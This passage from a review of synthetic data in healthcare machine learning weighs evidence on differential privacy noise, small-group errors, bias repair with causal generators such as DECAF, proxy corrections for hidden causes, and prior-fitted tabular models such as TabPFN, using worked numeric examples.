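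Generators of the kind that Andrey and colleagues study add enough random noise to the counts they take from the real data to hide any one patient. Since one patient changes any count by at most one, a count of 50 gets as much noise as a count of 5,000, which makes the relative error in the smaller count far larger.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients with the risks in the marker example, and its generator does keep a separate risk for each group. The developer chooses an ε of 1 and divides it equally among 50 tables of counts. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 71 patients to every count.

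| Patients with the marker | Number | Number who are ill | Real risk | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4,500 | 1,800 | 40% | 1.6 points |
| Group B | 500 | 50 | 10% | 14 points |

If we treat the number of patients with the marker as exact, the noise pushes group B's risk above the 20% threshold in about 18% of runs. A model trained on records from those runs would recommend unnecessary treatment for group B, even though the generator had the right structure. For group A to fall below the threshold, the noise would have to lower its count of ill patients by 900, which practically never happens. Drawing more synthetic records does not help, because the program adds the noise before it generates any.

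Published experiments mostly agree with this calculation. Bhanot and colleagues report that earlier researchers found larger gaps between groups in models trained on differentially private data. Andrey and colleagues cite evidence that the noise can make synthetic data less useful for under-represented groups, but add that the effect depends on the generator and can be reversed. One possible reason is that a program may replace negative counts with zero, which raises small counts on average and can make a very small group too large in the synthetic data.

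*Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness* notes that earlier researchers advised against using synthetic data to train or evaluate tools for real use, though many see it as a way to open sensitive records to research. Researchers could develop a model on synthetic data and still follow that advice by retraining the finished model on the real records.

### Groups too small to check

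Some groups have too few patients for a reliable test. In *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) used data from 288 Aboriginal mothers in Western Australia. They wanted to predict psychological distress around childbirth from the mothers' answers to a screening programme that Aboriginal women and Elders helped design.

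The best model overall was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from each answer and from some pairs of answers. Trained on real records alone, it had an F1 score of 0.752. This score combines the share of distressed mothers that the model identifies with the share of its alerts that are correct. When the team doubled the training set with records from TVAE, the score on held-out real mothers rose to 0.817. A random forest had reached 0.771 without synthetic records, so the gain over the best model trained only on real records was smaller.

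The AUC rose only from 0.933 to 0.934, so the synthetic records did not make the model better at ranking mothers by risk. Lowering the decision threshold might have raised the F1 score just as much. The team also picked this result from three generators, eight amounts of synthetic data and five kinds of model, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is. With records from a Gaussian copula, the same kind of model did worse than with real records alone.

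Wang and colleagues say that their sample was too small to compare errors reliably by age, region, language group or number of previous births. If a team held out a fifth of 288 mothers for testing, a language group that made up a tenth of the sample would have about six mothers in the test set. If the model were right about five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in that group would run from 36% to nearly 100%. The dataset also did not record which of the six sites each mother attended, so Wang and colleagues could not test whether the model worked at a new site.

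A generator can also blur small categories. In *Privacy-preserving synthetic data from a national CIDP registry*, Signori, Schirinzi and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic data from an Italian study of chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyradiculoneuropathy (CIDP), a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The study compared the diets and habits of 195 patients with those of 195 healthy people.

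Signori and colleagues built separate generators for men and women, so the synthetic data contained exactly the right number of each. It also reproduced the main findings well. Eating fish at least once a week was associated with 0.52 times the odds of having the disease in the real data and 0.44 times in the synthetic data. But some categories of foods such as meat and cheese were off by about six percentage points among patients, or about 12 people out of 195. The team describes this as mild smoothing and warns that it could affect very small groups.

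For ultra-rare forms of the disease, they recommend using the original records or a generator designed to preserve rare events. But they also name the study of under-represented subgroups as one of the main uses of synthetic data, provided the registry has recorded those subgroups systematically. Their own test cannot support that use for the clinical variants of CIDP, because the synthetic dataset had variables for diet, habits and sex but none for the form of the disease.

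### The dispute over underserved patients

Supporters argue that generators can add records for the groups that are scarce in real datasets. Vanin, Hagar and Glazier (2026), in *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, point out that data tend to be scarcest for the patients who most need reliable predictions. They propose filling the gaps with simulations of living tissue, which can draw on biological knowledge missing from the patient records, and testing the resulting models on independent real data.

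In *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, Baggio (2026) calls this kind of hope a possible "false promise" for underserved populations. Her example is a dataset in which people from deprived areas make up 0.5% of the records but 15% of the population. A developer could generate the missing records with a neural network, but the network would have to infer these people's illnesses, behaviour and care from very few real cases and from people unlike them.

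A simple calculation supports her concern. A dataset of 2,000 records would contain only ten people from deprived areas, and the developer would need to generate about 340 more to bring the group to 15% of the dataset. Suppose the group's real risk of illness is 30%. There is a 15% chance that at most one of the ten is ill. A generator that copied the observed rate would then give the whole group a risk of 10% or less. With a treatment threshold of 20%, the model would advise against treating them, even though the dataset would look representative.

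Baggio also argues that generators copy unequal treatment. If hospitals have admitted Black patients to intensive care later than White patients, the records make it look as if Black patients need intensive care only when they are sicker than White patients. If a generator reproduces this pattern, a model trained on its records will learn it. Andrey and colleagues' measure would not detect the problem, because it uses the real data as its standard.

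Her claim that generators amplify such biases, rather than just copy them, has less support. She acknowledges the objection that if nobody can see inside the generator, nobody can tell whether it has increased or reduced a bias. She replies that this uncertainty is itself an ethical problem, since the possible harms include wrong diagnoses and unsuitable treatment. But a developer can measure the finished model's errors on real patients without seeing inside the generator.

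Baggio criticizes neural networks but accepts that people can inspect older generators such as Bayesian networks. But inspection helps only if someone thinks to look for the missing difference. The marker generator has only two probabilities, and anyone could read both without learning that group B exists.

She also worries about consent, because generators create stand-ins for people who had no say in how the data represent them. This objection applies less to the study by Wang and colleagues, where the Aboriginal mothers agreed to the research use of their data and an Aboriginal health ethics committee approved the work. The team writes that synthetic data should not replace consent or community control.

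Supporters need to show that synthetic records improve decisions for real members of the group, compared with training on the real records alone. An improvement in the overall score is not enough, as BayesBoost's results show. Supporters also need to say where the extra information comes from. In the imaging work that Kulynych and colleagues describe, it came from a wide collection of other images, but a generator fitted only to the ten people from deprived areas has no such source.

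Critics need to show that the synthetic records lead to worse decisions for the group than the available alternatives would, since a model trained on ten real people from deprived areas may be just as wrong about them. Baggio would rather remove the barriers that keep such people out of research, and she fears that synthetic data will reduce the pressure on institutions to do so. She offers no measurements of this effect.

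As with the surgical patients, a small test can be enough to expose the error. In the marker example, the model predicts a 7.5% risk of illness for group B patients without the marker. If a hospital recruited 50 such patients, about 15 would be ill, whereas the model's prediction implies about four. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance.

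## The case that generators can be corrected or widened

Once a test has exposed an error like the one in the marker example, the developer can add the missing difference to the generator and draw new records. Some researchers see this as the main advantage of synthetic data. Collected records also contain assumptions about which patients came to the hospital and what the staff noted, but nobody lists them. A hand-built generator stores its assumptions as numbers in a file, so if pneumonia affects 10% of the generated patients and 2% of the clinic's, the developer can correct the rate by changing one number.

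A developer can also change an assumption to find out what depends on it. Suppose experts disagree about whether 10% or 30% of patients with only a fever are urgent. The developer trains a model at each value and compares the advice. With a decision threshold of 17%, the advice differs, so a study of these patients would be worth its cost. If the experts' estimates ranged from 20% to 40% instead, their disagreement would not change the advice.

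Critics reply that somebody still has to know what is wrong with the generator, or at least where to look. Developers have tried to avoid this problem by sampling more records of the patients a model handles poorly, by editing causal links, and by training one model on a very wide range of generators.

### Sampling more of the difficult patients

Draghi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and handling data bias within primary healthcare data*, describe BayesBoost, one of the generators that Alattal and colleagues later compared. The developer chooses a disease and one attribute, such as ethnicity. The program then works as follows:

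1. It trains a naive Bayes model on most of the records and applies it to the rest.
2. It collects the patients whose predicted probability of disease lies between 0.4 and 0.7, on the assumption that the model is unsure about them because it has seen too few like them.
3. It fits a Bayesian network to the original records.
4. For each uncertain patient, it fixes some of that patient's values in the network and samples the others, which produces several similar patients.
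5. It adds the new patients to the original records.

The team tested the method on two artificial datasets modelled on the records of British family doctors, with 499,344 and 779,546 patients. In one experiment, they deliberately reduced the share of White patients and of the group labelled "other", and increased the share of everyone else. BayesBoost correctly identified both groups as too rare. The table gives the results for predicting stroke or heart attack.

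| Training records | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.792 | 0.85 |
| With the deliberate fault | 0.597 | 0.78 |
| Fault, then BayesBoost | 0.754 | 0.80 |
| Fault, then SMOTE | 0.715 | 0.81 |

BayesBoost recovered most of the lost accuracy but little of the lost AUC, and SMOTE did slightly better on AUC without using ethnicity. The experiment also reverses the usual problem, since White patients are the largest group in Britain.

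When the team applied BayesBoost to the same data without introducing a fault, it identified several Asian and Black groups as needing more patients. Accuracy rose from 0.795 to 0.830, while the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.73. Accuracy is a poor guide here because other figures in the paper imply that only about 8% of the test patients had the disease. A model that predicted "no" for everyone would therefore be right 92% of the time. The higher accuracy may only reflect fewer false alarms, which a higher threshold would also achieve.

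Draghi and colleagues also tried choosing the difficult patients by a fairness measure. The share of ill patients that the model detected rose from about 30% to 82%, but the share of its alerts that were correct fell from 37% to 20%, and fairness did not improve on every measure. They did not report results by ethnic group, but Alattal and colleagues did, and found that some gaps between groups grew.

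The search for uncertain patients can miss those for whom the model is confident but wrong. In the marker example, naive Bayes would give group B patients a risk of about 34% with the marker and 7% without it. Both are outside the 40% to 70% range, so BayesBoost would flag nobody in group B, the group that gets the wrong advice. The new patients also add no information about any group, because the network that generates them is fitted to the existing records.

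### Synthetic images for groups with few examples

Medical images provide better evidence that extra sampling can help. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models, neural networks that turn random noise into an image in many small steps, to generate images with a given diagnosis from a given group or hospital. They drew equal numbers from each group, kept every disease as common as in the real data, and trained diagnostic models on the real and synthetic images together.

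For chest X-rays, the training set had 201,055 images from one collection, and the test set had 17,723 from another. The synthetic images raised the average AUC by 5.2% and narrowed the AUC gap between men and women by 44.6%. On new images from the first collection, they narrowed the gap between racial groups by 31.7%.

In an experiment on skin conditions, the training set was limited to at most 100 images from the rarer sex. With synthetic images added, the model caught 27.3% more high-risk conditions on images similar to the training set, and 63.5% more on images from an Australian population. These are relative increases, so a rise from 40% to about 65% would count as 63.5%.

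The study measured how well the models diagnosed each group as well as how often they gave a positive result, so a model could not appear fair by guessing.

Some of the gains could mostly be achieved by a simpler method, or relied on extra data. One task was to find breast cancer cells in tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training images. The best model trained with synthetic images was 48.5% more accurate than a plain model, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on real images with randomly altered colours. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so varying the colours solved most of the problem. In the skin study, the diffusion model had also learned from unlabelled Australian images. A clinic wanting the same benefit would have to supply images of its own patients, though not their diagnoses.

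Ktena and colleagues recommend the method for developers who cannot collect more data, not as a replacement for collecting good, representative data. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to tabular data.

### Removing an unfair link

Adding more records of a group does not help if those records reflect unequal treatment. In *DECAF*, Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) proposed removing the link responsible for that treatment from the generator before it produces any records.

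DECAF is a generative adversarial network built on a causal graph, in which each arrow means that one variable influences another. Each variable has its own small neural network, whose only inputs are random noise and the values of the variables that point to it. DECAF fills in each record in the order of the arrows, as with a Bayesian network.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of patients are White and 20% are Black, and that among equally ill patients the hospital admitted 60% of the White ones and 40% of the Black ones to intensive care. To cut the arrow from race to admission, the program gives the admission network a race drawn at random instead of the patient's own. The patient's real race stays in the record. Everyone then has the same chance of admission:

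0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

If 60% was the right rate for everybody, this correction spreads the undertreatment evenly and leaves all patients slightly worse off than the White patients were. The developer could instead set every patient's race to White in the input to the admission network, which gives 60%. Van Breugel and colleagues describe both options and prefer setting race to a fixed value when the developer knows which group suffered the bias, which the program cannot determine from the graph.

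The DECAF paper tests the method on 379 credit applications, after adding a known bias by randomly refusing applicants from one ethnic group. It then measures how well models predict the original decisions for that group. Models trained on DECAF's records had an AUC of 0.713 with the unfair link in place and 0.877 with it removed. A cruder method, deleting the ethnicity column before fitting a different generator, reached 0.827. These results are good evidence that the repair works when the developer knows exactly which link is wrong.

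Real injustice rarely enters data at a single known point. It can act through other variables, as when a lender rejects applicants from certain postcodes and thereby rejects the ethnic groups who live there. Developers therefore have to decide in which ways group membership may legitimately affect the outcome. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, tested different choices with nine generators, on US census data about income and court data about reoffending. The table gives their results for diffusion models on the income data. The gap is the difference between groups in the share of real people whom a trained model predicts to have a high income.

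| Links removed | Gap between groups | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.805 |
| Direct link from group to income | 0.159 | 0.805 |
| All routes except those through accepted variables, such as education | 0.039 | 0.622 |
| All routes | 0.025 | 0.493 |

Removing only the direct link changed nothing, because the other variables carried the same information. Removing every route nearly closed the gap but left the model with an AUC of 0.493, which is no better than chance. The average loss in AUC across all the generators and both datasets was smaller, at about 0.07 for partial removal and 0.15 for full removal.

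Golob and colleagues also compared cuts inside one generator, MST, with eight standard ways of adjusting the data or the model afterwards. On the income data, removing all routes left a gap of 0.006, against 0.015 for the best adjustment that did not make the model collapse. On the court data, the adjustment left a much smaller gap, 0.023 against 0.148. They argue that a cut inside the generator still has an advantage because people who download the records cannot undo it. That advantage matters more for a public dataset than for a hospital that trains its own model and can adjust it directly.

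A more basic objection for diagnosis is that cutting the link between group and illness removes information doctors need when groups really differ in risk, as in the marker example. Equalised odds, which compares groups separately among ill and well patients, suits medicine better. But van Breugel and colleagues state that DECAF cannot guarantee equalised odds or calibration, because both depend on the finished model as well as the data.

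The graph can also be wrong. In the credit experiment, deleting arrows at random made the synthetic data worse, but adding false arrows or reversing true ones did little harm. However, the team did not allow added arrows that opened a new route from ethnicity to approval. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) points out that bias audits of this kind rely on a single causal graph, though researchers can rarely be certain of it, and proposes a way to include that uncertainty in the result.

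### Causes that nobody recorded

Cutting a link cannot correct for a cause that is missing from the records. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) mentions a medical example. How well older people can look after themselves affects both whether they get a flu vaccine and whether they die, but health records seldom measure it.

| | People | Vaccinated | Risk of death without vaccine | Risk of death with vaccine |
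|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 500 | 100 | 10% | 9% |
| Not frail | 500 | 400 | 2% | 1.8% |

Overall, 3.2% of vaccinated people and 8.4% of unvaccinated people die. A generator fitted to records of vaccination and death reproduces these figures, and a model trained on its output correctly predicts that unvaccinated people are more likely to die. But a health service that uses the model to estimate the benefit of vaccinating everyone will expect to prevent 52 deaths per 1,000 people, when the real number is 6. Most of the apparent benefit exists because frail people seldom get the vaccine.

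A *proxy*, a recorded variable that depends on the hidden one, can sometimes correct the estimate. The paper suggests using prescriptions of donepezil, a dementia drug, as a proxy for frailty. Suppose that 30% of frail people take it and nobody else does, and that taking it has no other connection with vaccination or death. In the records, 6% of vaccinated and 24% of unvaccinated people take the drug. Dividing by 30% shows that 20% of the vaccinated and 80% of the unvaccinated are frail. Among people on the drug, 9% of the vaccinated and 10% of the unvaccinated die, and these are also the death rates for all frail people in each group. Subtracting the deaths of frail people from each group's total gives the death rates for everyone else. The estimated benefit then falls to the correct value of 6 per 1,000.

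*DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator that makes corrections of this kind. The developer trains it once, using ordinary records and a causal graph, and can then use it to answer every causal question that the graph and the available proxies are sufficient to settle. It did better than earlier methods in tests that included a network with three hidden causes and hundreds of causal questions. Its results are for continuous variables, so they do not cover a yes-or-no prescription like the one in the example.

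In *Beyond Realism*, a May 2026 interview published by the synthetic health data research project SYNTHIA, the developers suggest uses for the method in cancer, Alzheimer's disease and diabetes. They call the causal graph its main requirement and main limitation.

Using a proxy requires further assumptions. If the developer believed that 40% of frail people take donepezil, when the truth is 30%, the same calculation would give a benefit of 27 deaths prevented per 1,000. That is closer to the truth than 52, but still more than four times the true figure, and none of the intermediate figures looks impossible. Somebody would have to measure frailty in a sample of real patients to find the mistake.

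These corrections matter most when the model recommends actions. A model that only ranks people by their risk of death under current care doesn't have to represent why unvaccinated people die more often.

### Training across millions of generators

All of these repairs require a developer who can identify what is wrong with a particular generator. Another approach is to make the generator vary so much that real data probably fall within its range. In a small example of this, Le and colleagues found that their Captcha networks began to read real images only after they widened the generator with random distortions.

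*Prior-data fitted networks* take the idea much further. The best known is TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs. As *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains, its training data are purely synthetic tables from randomly constructed structural causal models. Such a model is a causal graph with a formula that computes each variable from its parents and some random noise. Training repeats four steps:

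1. Draw a random graph with random formulas, which together form a new generator.
2. Draw a table of records from that generator and choose one column as the label.
3. Hide the labels of some rows.
4. Show the network the whole table and adjust it so that it predicts the hidden labels better.

The next round uses a new generator, so the network cannot succeed by memorising any one generator. It has to learn to infer from the labelled rows what kind of table they come from. A hospital then gives the trained network a table of its own patients with known outcomes, plus a new patient whose outcome is unknown. The network processes all these records together and returns a probability for the new patient's outcome, without further training.

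The argument by Le and colleagues that training amounts to inference inside the generator still applies, but the inference now covers which generator is at work. If *g* is a generator and *D* the table of real patients, the network approximates

P(y | x, D) = sum over all g of P(y | x, g) × P(g | D)

Each generator makes its own prediction, and generators that fit the real patients better get more weight.

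Suppose there are only three generators, equally likely at first, that assign different risks of urgency to patients with only a fever. The hospital supplies records of 20 such patients, two of whom were urgent.

| Risk in the generator | Weight before the real records | Weight after them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 91% |
| 30% | 33% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% |

The prediction starts at 30% and falls to about 12%, which is below the 17% threshold, so the advice changes from acting to waiting. A model trained on the 30% generator alone would keep predicting 30%.

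The correction works only within the range of the generators. If the real risk were 2%, more records would push the prediction towards 10% but no lower, so a hospital with a threshold of 5% would get the wrong advice however many patient records it supplied. Real prior-data fitted networks cover a far larger range, but the critics' argument still holds for anything outside it.

### How TabPFN does on real tables

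The first version of TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the second version as the first model of its kind to outperform carefully tuned decision-tree methods on standard benchmarks. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September, presents a version that accepts a million rows and up to 6,000 columns. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, this version ranked first of 89 methods. Its slowest and most accurate variant beat the best conventional model in 96% of comparisons.

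The strongest evidence for the third position is that models trained on invented tables succeed on real ones, in more than one field. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) tested TabFM, a similar model from Google, on predicting whether companies' earnings would rise or fall. TabFM was more accurate than several tree-based models and a language model fine-tuned for the task. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 public datasets from medicine and biology. Models of this general type did best as a group, but tree-based models and tuned neural networks remained highly competitive, and the best choice depended on the data and the computing budget.

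Results on clinical data are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives scores for TabPFN-3, the previous version, and for XGBoost, which is trained from scratch on each dataset.

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill hospital patients) | 0.981 | 0.979 |
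| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

The leads on the first three datasets are within the variation between runs, but the losses on the intensive-care data are well outside it. The losses may occur because intensive-care staff order tests when they are worried about a patient, so a missing value is itself a clue to the patient's condition, and random generators may seldom produce that pattern. The scores are not enough to confirm this. The newer version may do better.

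Another difficulty is predicting for groups that were absent from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital or country. BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, includes tests of this. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks did best on new groups, later time periods and very large tables. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched those combinations on new groups and later periods.

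### What the choice of generators favours

Somebody still has to choose the random generators, and the choice affects the results. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first TabPFN mixed structural causal models with random neural networks, and later versions relied on a richer set of causal models. One offshoot, Real-TabPFN, continued its training on real tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Amazon's Mitra model added random tree ensembles, whose predictions change in sudden steps. Many clinical rules have such steps, for example a blood pressure cut-off.

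*Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reports that widening this mix further put Amazon's model ahead of all other single models on TabArena in November, two months after TabPFN-3.5 took first place. Prior Labs had adjusted the generators for TabPFN-3.5 towards wide tables, grouped data and columns with many categories, where earlier models of this type were weak. Both companies changed their assumptions after real data exposed a problem, which is how supporters say the process should work. Prior Labs also changed the network's design at the same time, so its results do not show how much the new generators contributed.

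Widening the generators also weakens the original argument for repair, which was that a developer can find the faulty number and change it. When a network has learned from millions of random generators, no single number is responsible for a wrong prediction about a patient.

The mix of generators matters most for small groups, because a few real records cannot outweigh a strong starting assumption. Among patients who have the marker, the real risk is 10% in group B and 40% in group A. Suppose that the two groups have the same risk in 95% of the training generators and differ by the real amount in the other 5%. The hospital supplies records for ten of these group B patients, one of whom was ill. The network should predict a risk of about 30%, which is above the 20% threshold, so it recommends treatment they do not need. With 20 patients, two of them ill, the prediction falls to 15% and the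 advice is right. If half of the training generators had included the difference, ten patients would have been enough to lower the prediction to 13%.

Benchmarks such as TabArena score each model on whole tables, so they would not reveal this error. To check for it, a hospital needs outcomes for real members of the group, some to give the network as examples and others to test it on.
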